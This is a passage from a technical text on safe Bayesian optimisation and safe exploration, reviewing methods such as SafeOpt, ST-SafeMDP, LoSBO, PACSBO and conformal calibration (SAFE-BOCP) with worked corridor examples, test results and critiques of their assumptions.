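### A racing car with an optimistic model

In their discussion of wrong settings, Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that reported safety violations with DevBot 2.0, a full-size autonomous racing car, at a circuit in Spain. After each lap, a version of SafeOpt chose what fraction of the car's theoretical maximum acceleration to use on the next lap. Several limits defined safety, including a maximum wheel slip of 10%.

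Most of the models described so far assume an average score of zero before any readings. Here the engineers built in their experience of driving. The model started from a predicted wheel slip of

10·exp(5.5(θ − 1)) percent

at factor θ, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. At a factor of 0.9, the prediction is 5.8%, so even two standard deviations above it the slip is only 7.8%. By this rule, every factor up to 0.96 was already in the safe class before the car had moved.

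The real car slipped more than predicted and exceeded the limit during the 14-lap run. The engineers attributed this to a mismatch between the model's starting assumption and the car. The algorithm's final factor was 0.83, below the 0.9 they had found by manual tuning.

They had chosen a short lengthscale of 0.04 to be cautious, but in this model it had the opposite effect. With a short lengthscale, a reading has little effect on predictions for other settings, so the starting assumption determines how the agent classes settings it hasn't tried. That assumption leaves them uncertain in the corridor, but it made them safe for the car, where a bad lap at one factor hardly changed the prediction for a factor 0.1 away.

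The violations did no harm. The safety driver noticed no instability and the data showed none, so the engineers concluded that the 10% limit was probably too strict. The case shows that a wrong starting assumption can cause violations on real equipment, but one run is not enough to tell how often this happens.

Besides measurement error, the engineers had to deal with wind and dirt on the track, which changed how the car behaved from one lap to the next. A Gaussian process treats such changes as noise and learns the average, but at a setting whose average is exactly at the limit, about half the laps would exceed the limit. The engineers therefore gave the algorithm a stricter limit than the real one.

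### Certificates that expire

Wind varies around an average, but some hazards change permanently or come and go. Near the Moon's poles, a solar-powered rover can be safe in a sunlit square and lose power there when the shadows move. Once SafeMDP had classified that square as safe, it would never change that classification.

Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, developed ST-SafeMDP, an algorithm for hazards that change over time. The safety score g(t, s) and its kernel both depend on time as well as place. The simplest version multiplies a kernel for distance by a kernel for time, so a reading becomes less informative with age as well as with distance.

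Suppose the corridor's kernel has a time lengthscale of 10 steps, and the agent reads 1.0 at position 0. Five steps later, the interval at position 0 is [−0.08, 1.83], the same as position 1 had just after the reading. After ten steps it is [−0.99, 2.20], the same as position 2 had then, and the agent can no longer tell whether position 0 is safe. Without a new reading, position 0 stays certified as safe for about seven steps.

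The kernel in ST-SafeMDP is the sum of three parts. The first describes a fixed pattern over the map, and the second describes changes that affect every square equally. The third is the product of a distance kernel and a time kernel, and it describes local changes such as a moving shadow.

The certification rule gets a second Lipschitz constant, Lₜ, which limits how fast the score can change per time step. A state s is certified for time t if some state s′ that was permitted at time t − 1 satisfies

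l(t − 1, s′) − Lₛ·d(s, s′) − Lₜ ≥ h,

where l is the lower end of the interval and Lₛ is the ordinary Lipschitz constant for distance. Take a lower end of 0.79 at position 0, with Lₛ = 1 and Lₜ = 0.1. The rule certifies position 1 for the next step, because 0.79 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.31. If the agent takes no new readings and extends the same calculation, position 1 drops out after two steps and position 0 after twelve.

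### A way forward instead of a way back

When hazards change, returning to the old safe region no longer guarantees safety, because that region may have shrunk by the time the agent arrives. The agent must instead be able to move to a state that will be safe at the next step. This makes the definition circular, since the safe set at time t depends on the safe set at t + 1, which depends on the one at t + 2.

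Wachi and colleagues avoid this circularity by replacing the next safe set with a cautious substitute, the states that the current bounds can already certify two steps ahead. They subtract Lₜ twice to find these states. In the corridor, position 1 still qualifies, with a value of 0.79 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.41.

The rule ensures that the agent has a safe next move, but not that it has one after that. A rover could enter a patch of sunlight that shrinks at every step and have a certified move each time until the patch disappears. The paper therefore describes the rule as reducing, rather than eliminating, the chance of getting stuck.

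The agent chooses its next state from those one move away, preferring states that could enlarge the safe set. Among these, it picks the one with the highest sum of the predicted score and three times the interval width. SafeMDP uses only the width. Adding the predicted score favours states likely to stay safe for some time.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 100 random grids of 20 by 20 squares and on one square kilometre of terrain near the Moon's south pole. For the lunar terrain, each square's safety score was its brightness. In the table, "correct" is the share of squares labelled safe that were safe, and "found" is the share of all safe squares that the agent identified.

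| Method | Grids: failures in 100 runs | Correct | Found | Moon: unsafe actions | Correct | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 100% | 43% | 0 | 100% | 24% |
| Without the product kernel | 25 | 85% | 36% | 14 | 82% | 22% |
| Ignoring time | 36 | 78% | 28% | 17 | 72% | 21% |
| Random moves | 100 | – | – | 47 | – | – |

Of the squares that the model without time classed as safe, 22% were actually unsafe on the grids and 28% on the Moon. A model that added only a change over time common to all squares did little better, so most of the improvement came from the product kernel. ST-SafeMDP also found more of the safe squares than these two simpler models, so its extra safety in these tests did not come from exploring less.

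Brightness changed more gradually in the lunar test than it can on the real Moon. The researchers had five images of the area and filled in the rest of a 15-day mission by linear interpolation. This gave 200 time steps of about 1.8 hours, with about 50 steps between successive images. Brightness ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, so even a square that went from darkest to brightest between two images would change by only 0.04 per step. A real shadow has a fairly sharp edge and can cross a ten-metre square much faster. The paper excludes hazards that appear suddenly between one step and the next, and the interpolation also removed them from the test data.

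As in the other rover experiments, the researchers fixed β at 2 instead of using the much larger value in their safety theorem.

### When the safe seed becomes unsafe

Machines change too, as parts wear out or demand shifts. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, adapted SafeOpt to this situation. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, widens each old interval before intersecting it with the new one:

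Cₖ = (Cₖ₋₁ widened by L at each end) ∩ Qₖ,

where L is the most the score can have changed since the last step. The certification rule also subtracts L, so the safe set can shrink. If it becomes empty, the algorithm stops. This is reasonable for a program that tunes a machine, provided the machine has a safe way to shut down. A rover that stops is still somewhere.

Widening is sound if the true score has changed by at most L, but it can hide a wrong kernel. At position 1 of the corridor, the intervals [−0.08, 1.83] and [−0.54, −0.15] do not intersect, which would have revealed the contradiction. Widening the first by 0.1 creates an extremely narrow overlap, from −0.18 to −0.15. This overlap lies entirely above the threshold, so position 1 still counts as safe. An agent should therefore treat an intersection much narrower than either of the intervals that produced it as a possible sign of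 a wrong kernel.

Li and colleagues first tested TVSafeOpt against SafeOpt on an artificial problem in which the safe region was a disc that moved back and forth every 50 steps. Both algorithms started from the same safe point, which later fell outside the disc. SafeOpt still classified that point as safe because it never removes points from its safe set. At the three times shown in the paper, TVSafeOpt's safe set contained only safe points, while SafeOpt's included unsafe ones. TVSafeOpt also lost 77% less reward in total.

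The second test simulated a station with three gas compressors that wore down while demand changed. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 74% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, counting every unsafe setting that the algorithm considered safe, whether or not it tried it. However, TVSafeOpt covered 40% less of the truly safe region and lost 75% more reward, which were larger drawbacks than in the first test. About a quarter of SafeOpt's errors remained, although the abstract says that the method "ensures safety" in this case study.

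Both methods require the designer to know how fast safety can change. If this is unknown, the agent can use an ordinary model and discard old data, either on a schedule or when new readings no longer fit. Stenger and colleagues describe an application of discarding data when readings no longer fit to a quadcopter whose dynamics changed over time. Li and colleagues object that such a trigger may not respond reliably. The trigger also depends on the agent taking a reading where the change shows. In the corridor, an agent measuring at position 0 might learn nothing about a new hazard at position 3 until it went there.

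## Repairs: safety rules that rest on weaker assumptions

The proven multiplier stopped SafeOpt's violations in the 10,000-run tests, but only when the designer knew the RKHS norm of the safety function. Researchers have since looked for safety rules that don't need this number. LoSBO removes the Gaussian process from the safety rule. PACSBO and its successor estimate the norm from data, and conformal methods widen the intervals after violations.

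### A safety rule without the model

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) comes from Fiedler and colleagues. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the measurement error. Suppose the algorithm tries a setting z and reads y. A setting x then joins the safe set if

y − E − L·d(z, x) ≥ h.

Each reading therefore certifies everything within a distance of (y − E − h)/L, and certified settings stay certified.

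In the corridor, with a threshold of −0.5, L = 1 and E = 0.3, a reading of 1.0 at position 0 certifies every position within 1.2 units as safe, so position 1 joins the safe set but position 2 doesn't. Unlike in the Gaussian process examples, the lengthscale doesn't affect the classes.

The safety proof is a short induction. The safe seed contains only safe settings. Suppose the same is true of the safe set after some number of readings, and let the next reading be y = f(z) + ε, where the error ε is at most E in size. For any setting x that this reading adds,

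f(x) ≥ f(z) − L·d(z, x) = y − ε − L·d(z, x) ≥ y − E − L·d(z, x) ≥ h.

The first inequality follows from the definition of a Lipschitz constant, the second from the noise bound, and the last from the rule. The enlarged set is therefore also safe, and LoSBO never tries anything outside it.

This argument does not use the kernel, the posterior mean or the multiplier. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to try next, so a bad model can waste trials but cannot cause a violation. The designer can change the lengthscale or the multiplier during a run without losing the guarantee. The guarantee also has no failure probability δ, because no violations can occur as long as L and E are valid.

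The proof also doesn't require the errors to average to zero, so LoSBO would remain safe with a biased sensor if E covered both the bias and the random noise.

### When the slope or noise limit is wrong

The designer now has to choose L and E correctly. Suppose the true score falls from 0.8 at position 0 to −0.6 at position 1, a drop of 1.4, but the designer has assumed L = 1. With E = 0.3, the rule certifies position 1 after any reading of 0.8 or more at position 0. If the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, the first reading will be that high about half the time.

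A noise bound that is too low causes rarer errors, but they accumulate. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, no finite bound E is strictly valid. An error above 0.3 occurs in 0.13% of readings, but the chance of at least one is 13% over 100 readings and 74% over 1,000. Not every error leads to a violation, since the neighbouring setting may be safe anyway. But LoSBO certifies from the most favourable reading instead of averaging repeated readings as a Gaussian process does, and it never withdraws a certification.

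Setting L too high is safe but slows or stops exploration, as it does in SafeMDP.

Tokmak and colleagues object that L and E are also unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that L can't be determined from data, because the readings used to estimate it would already have to be safe. They argue for using L and E because engineers may know both limits from experience, but cannot interpret a norm.

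Fiedler and colleagues also recommend considering an E of twice the true noise bound. A setting just above the threshold is safe, but noise may push its reading below the threshold, and an operator who sees that might trigger an emergency stop. With this larger E, every setting that LoSBO newly certifies is far enough above the threshold that its readings stay above it.

### LoSBO against SafeOpt

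The comparison used the same 100 synthetic functions and number of runs as the SafeOpt tests. SafeOpt used the computed multiplier and the correct norm of 10. LoSBO used a fixed multiplier of 2, which is too small for these functions but affects only which trials it chooses.

| | SafeOpt, computed multiplier | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that never started | 30.40% | 0.018% |
| Runs with a violation | 0% | 0% |
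| Final performance | 82.45% | 90.90% |

LoSBO also performed slightly better than SafeOpt with a fixed multiplier of 2, which did violate the constraint.

The main reason is the width of the safety margin at the start. The noise never exceeded 0.01 and E was 0.02, so LoSBO's lower bound at the starting point was at most 0.03 below the true score. SafeOpt's lower bound there was about 1.0 below its mean after one reading.

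Some of this advantage comes from the noise settings rather than the safety rule. SafeOpt's model assumed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the largest possible error. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.01, the same formula gives a margin of about 0.14 after one reading. This is still wider than LoSBO's, but SafeOpt would probably have got stuck much less often.

LoSBO received valid values of E and L, so its proof already ruled out violations, and the zero violations in the test are not independent evidence of safety. The test does provide evidence about exploration, for which LoSBO has no theorem. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO would fail to explore properly on some unusual functions, although they found none. For example, if the Gaussian process's upper bounds are too low, LoSBO may wrongly reject every further setting as not worth certifying.

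Another test gave both algorithms a lengthscale four times too long. LoSBO's performance suffered less than SafeOpt's, and SafeOpt also violated the constraint. The paper gives SafeOpt's violation rate as 12.57% of all runs, and as 943 out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the average rate can't exceed the worst function's rate, but either is far above the permitted 1%.

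SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around settings it has tried, so a variant by Fiedler and colleagues, LoS-GP-UCB, can search inside each ball with standard optimisation software instead of using a grid.

### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach keeps SafeOpt's safety rule but replaces the designer's guess at the norm with an estimate. The estimate can start from the norm of the Gaussian process mean, which the algorithm can compute. *PACSBO* reports tests in which this norm approached the true one from below as readings accumulated, so using it directly would make the intervals too narrow.

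PACSBO first uses a neural network to get a better estimate of the norm. The network learns from SafeOpt runs on artificial functions with known norms. Its inputs are the norm of the mean and a measure of how densely the algorithm has sampled the space.

The algorithm then checks the estimate against q random functions. Each passes through the readings, allowing for noise, and varies randomly elsewhere. The estimate B must be at least as large as their average norm plus a margin

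w = D·√( ln(2/δ) / 2q ),

where D is the difference between the largest and smallest norms such functions can have. With D = 10, δ = 0.1 and 5,000 functions, w is 0.17. If B fails the check, PACSBO generates more random functions and eventually increases B. In one illustration with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable B fell from 5.71 after five readings to 2.96 after twenty and 1.71 after fifty.

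In 2025, Tokmak and colleagues replaced the average with a high percentile. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions and, with their settings, can discard nearly 80 of those with the largest norms. B is therefore roughly the 92nd percentile of the norms, or the neural network's estimate if that is higher.

They also estimate separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried. A safety function often changes most abruptly among unsafe settings. For example, a system that multiplies its distance from a target by 0.9999 at each step slowly approaches the target, while one that multiplies it by 1.0001 eventually moves far away. A single norm for the whole space has to allow for such abrupt changes, even if the algorithm never tries settings near them.

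### What "probably approximately correct" covers

In learning theory, a "probably approximately correct" guarantee has two layers of probability. In the 2025 algorithm, the inner statement is that B is at least the true norm with a probability of at least 90%. The outer layer covers the risk that the 1,000 random functions are an unrepresentative sample. With at least 99% confidence, they are good enough for the inner statement to hold.

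Measurement noise adds another 1% chance of failure. The safety theorem therefore guarantees only about an 89% chance (0.90 × 0.99) of a run without violations, again with 99% confidence. By comparison, Fiedler and colleagues allowed a 1% chance of violations in their SafeOpt tests. A designer can tighten the 2025 guarantee, but the algorithm can then discard fewer large norms, which raises B and slows exploration.

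The earlier objection that readings alone give only a lower bound on the norm still holds. Here, the upper bound comes from the procedure used to generate the random functions.

That recipe adds up N copies of the kernel with random weights between −a and a. Before any readings, the typical (root-mean-square) norm of such a function is a·√(N/3), which is 5.8 with PACSBO's usual settings and 12.9 with the 2025 settings. The designer no longer chooses B, but still chooses N and a, and so still assumes in advance how rough the safety function is likely to be.

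The same choice appears in the theorems as an assumption. PACSBO assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least the true norm. The 2025 paper assumes that the true norm and the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to a prior belief, because a real safety function is a single fixed function and nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it.

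The researchers' main test of the estimate used 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. The algorithm underestimated the norm for two of them, well within the permitted 10%. But these functions were also built by adding up copies of the kernel, and all their norms were below the 12.9 typical of the recipe. The test shows that the estimate works when its assumption is roughly true.

### Tests with wrong settings

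The PACSBO paper also tests a deliberately bad recipe, in which the largest weight is reduced from 1 to 0.04. This lowers the typical norm to 0.23, while the function's true norm is 2. SafeOpt with an assumed norm of 0.4 tried an unsafe setting, while PACSBO raised its estimate and stayed safe. The paper notes that in such a case the neural network alone may provide the estimate, and the formal guarantee then means little.

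In the wrong-kernel test mentioned earlier, the 2025 algorithm stayed safe with every kernel, but the test used only one synthetic function. This is weak evidence because SafeOpt's failure rate varied greatly between functions.

The published listing of the 2025 algorithm also disagrees with its proof in a way that matters for safety. At each step, the listing keeps the larger of the old and new estimates, while the proof keeps the smaller. The listing can't be right as printed, because the first estimate is infinite and would never come down. But under the proof's version the estimate can never go up, so if early readings from a smooth area gave a low value, later evidence of roughness could not correct it.

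The practical results are still encouraging. Tokmak and colleagues took control policies trained in six standard simulations and changed the simulated conditions, for example by adding wind. They then used the algorithm to adjust the policies by adding a constant to each action. It improved the reward in every task without violating the constraint. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when the assumed norm was low, in one task by crashing a lunar lander. With a high assumed norm, it mostly explored little or stopped early. On a real rotating pendulum, the algorithm improved the controller in 30 trials, all of them safe.

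### Letting violations set the multiplier

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* presents SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that limits the share of trials that violate the constraint to a target α instead of trying to prevent every violation. This limit holds for any safety function, so the user doesn't need to know the function's norm or Lipschitz constant, or choose a correct kernel.

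Online conformal prediction is a way to correct a model's margins of error by checking its past predictions against what happened. SAFE-BOCP keeps a running score e, which rises after a violation and falls after a safe trial:

new e = e + η(v − a).

Here v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, η sets how strongly the algorithm reacts, and a is an internal target slightly different from α. The algorithm uses e as the nominal coverage of its intervals, so e = 0.9 gives 90% intervals and a multiplier of 1.64. The multiplier is zero when e is 0 or below and infinite when e is 1 or above, in which case only the safe seed remains.

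For a run of T trials that starts with a score of e₁, the internal target is

a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η) / (T − 1).

One of the paper's experiments used 50 trials, a target of 30% and η = 2. If e starts at 0.9, a is 0.285. Each safe trial then lowers e by 0.57, and each violation raises it by 1.43. A run might begin like this:

| Trial | Multiplier | Outcome | e afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | Safe | 0.33 |
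| 2 | 0.43 | Safe | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | Violation | 1.19 |
| 4 | Infinite | Safe, from the seed | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.88 | Safe | 0.05 |

By the third trial the intervals have zero width, and the algorithm treats every setting with a predicted score above the threshold as safe. After the violation, it returns to the seed for one trial. Unlike SafeOpt, SAFE-BOCP rebuilds its safe set for every trial, so a larger multiplier can shrink the set.

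The guarantee follows from counting violations. The algorithm stays in the seed whenever e is 1 or more, so a violation can happen only when e is below 1. Each violation raises e by η(1 − a), so e always stays below 1 + η(1 − a). After T trials, the number of violations equals aT plus the total change in e divided by η. The limit on e bounds this change, which keeps the number of violations below Tα. In the example, Tα is 15, so at most 14 of the 50 trials can be unsafe, however inaccurate the model's predictions are.

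The paper states this theorem for every target above zero, but the proof works only if a is positive, so the target must allow for more than one violation in the run. With 50 trials and a target of 1%, a single violation gives a rate of 2%, which is above the target. The theorem also requires a seed that stays safe and that the algorithm can return to for any trial.

If the readings are noisy, the algorithm may miss a violation. The version for noisy readings counts any reading below a cut-off slightly above the safety threshold as a violation. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 25 trials and a 90% chance of meeting the target, the cut-off is 0.26 above the threshold. A safe setting with a true score 0.2 above the threshold would then count as a violation about three times in four. To set the cut-off, the designer needs a bound on how often large errors occur, or a sample of past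 errors to estimate one.

### What calibration gains and costs

SAFE-BOCP was compared with SafeOpt on a synthetic problem, with results averaged over 1,000 runs. In the tests with a wrong kernel, the model's lengthscale was 2.7 instead of the true 0.9.

With this kernel and a target violation rate of 30%, SafeOpt exceeded the target for much of the run, even though it had the correct norm for the true kernel. SAFE-BOCP stayed below the target throughout and found a slightly better setting, reaching 97.5% of the best safe value compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

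In a test of 20 trials with a correct model and a target violation rate of 10%, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best value, while SAFE-BOCP was allowed one violation per run and reached 84.5%. Accepting violations therefore gains very little here if the designer trusts the kernel and the norm. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt's violation rate exceeded 10% and SAFE-BOCP's did not, so the main benefit of calibration is protection against a wrong model.

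The noisy tests gave a similar result. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met the requirement only when the noise was large, because its intervals were then wide enough to keep it cautious. SAFE-BOCP met the requirement at every noise level tested.

### Comparing with a treatment the patient did not receive

Sometimes "safe" means "not much worse than the usual option". *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) gives the example of a trial of a new drug for high blood pressure. Each patient should do at least nearly as well as they would on the standard drug, and the team accepts a 1% violation rate. Checking this requires knowing how a patient who takes the new drug would have done on the standard one, which nobody observes.

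Their method predicts the missing result from past patients who received standard care. It trains a predictor on some of the records and uses the rest to see how far the true results exceed the predictions. This gives an upper bound U that the missing result exceeds with a probability of at most ε. The safety score for the patient is then

result with the new drug − U + ω,

where ω is the shortfall the team will tolerate.

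Suppose the predictor expects the standard drug to lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, the added margin is 3 and ω is 2. If the new drug lowers it by 12, the score is 12 − 13 + 2 = 1, and the treatment counts as safe. If the reduction is only 10, the score is −1 and counts as a violation, even though the standard drug might have done no better. SAFE-BOCP uses these scores in its update. Some real violations go uncounted because U is sometimes too low. The method compensates by lowering its target slightly.

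This version brings back an assumption that SAFE-BOCP had removed. The past records must be comparable with the new patients, or the team must know how to reweight them. For example, if the trial hospital has older patients than the hospital that supplied the records, the method gives more weight to records of older people. Avery and colleagues report that the method met its target in a chemical-reaction simulator and on film ratings.

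The strict 1% target in the drug example requires a trial with more than 100 patients, because otherwise the internal target isn't positive.

### Which failures a rate can limit

A limit on the violation rate makes sense when trials can continue as usual after a failure, such as a poor film recommendation or a drug that works slightly less well than the standard one for a few patients. It is less suitable for a rover that could fall off a cliff, because there would be no later safe trials to bring down the average.

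SAFE-BOCP is also unsuitable for irreversible failures because it widens its intervals only after a violation, so it adds no extra margin before the first one. Safe trials narrow the intervals, as the table above shows, and a long safe period eventually reduces the multiplier to zero. At that point, a setting whose predicted score is exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of being unsafe, even if the model is correct. The update is also the same whether the score falls just below the threshold or the machine is destroyed.

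When failures are irreversible, the designer needs a guarantee of no violations, which requires some assumption about places the agent hasn't visited. LoSBO's assumptions are easier to check than SafeOpt's. If the designer can't justify even a maximum slope, none of these methods provides a sound reason to leave the safe seed.

### From machine settings to moving agents

All these methods were first developed for tuning settings, where the algorithm can switch directly from any option to any other. Moving agents have to travel between states, and this affects each repair differently.

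LoSBO's rule would be easy to adapt to a rover on a grid with known moves. The designer would replace the lower end of the interval in SafeMDP's certification rule with y − E and keep the checks for reachability and returnability. The safety part of SafeMDP's proof would still hold because it only needs every certified state to be safe, but the part about complete exploration would fail because it relies on the model's intervals to certify new states. The adapted rule could still fail near rocks and cliffs, where safety can change abruptly between neighboring states.

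Norm estimation has been used on control tasks, including the lunar lander and the pendulum, but the algorithm classified policy settings rather than states. Each trial was a complete run with one policy, and a low score counted as a violation.

Conformal calibration has gone furthest in this direction. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, apply it at every step of an agent that is still learning how it moves. The agent has a safety score g(s) that must stay at or above zero, and it may take an action only if

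predicted g(next state) − S ≥ (1 − c)·g(current state).

S is a margin based on past prediction errors, and c limits how quickly the agent may approach danger. With c = 0.5 and a current score of 0.4, the predicted next score minus S must be at least 0.2. An action with a predicted score of 0.26 passes if S is 0.05 and fails if S is 0.08.

The agent sets S to a high percentile of its past errors and adjusts the percentile as it goes. An error larger than S is a miss. Suppose the agent aims for a 5% miss rate, uses a learning rate of 0.05 and starts at the 95th percentile. A miss raises the percentile to 99.75, and an accurate prediction lowers it to 94.75. Nineteen accurate predictions cancel out one miss, so the long-run miss rate stays near 5%.

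This guarantee covers prediction errors, not safety violations. An error is harmless if the agent is far from danger or if the next state turns out safer than predicted. But an error rate of 5% means 15 errors in a 300-step episode, and a single error at the edge of an obstacle could cause a collision. Zhou and colleagues state their theorem as a probability for each step, but the update controls only the average error rate over many steps.

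SAFE-BOCP's limit on violations also depends on always being able to go back to the seed when its score e reaches 1. A moving robot can't jump to a safe place when its margin becomes very large, and there may be no action that passes the test. It would need a separate way to stop or retreat, such as the fallback policies of SOOPER.

In simulation, the method kept a robot out of a circular obstacle. The same planner hit the obstacle when it had no safety rule, and also when it had the rule but no margin S. For each of three motion models, Zhou and colleagues ran 10 learning processes of 50 episodes each. The smallest safety score in any episode averaged between 0.008 and 0.021. At 0.008, the robot clears the obstacle by about 1% of the obstacle's radius. A simulated pendulum also stayed within its limits, even though the controller assumed a mass and length 20% too high. The researchers leave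 tests on real machines to future work.
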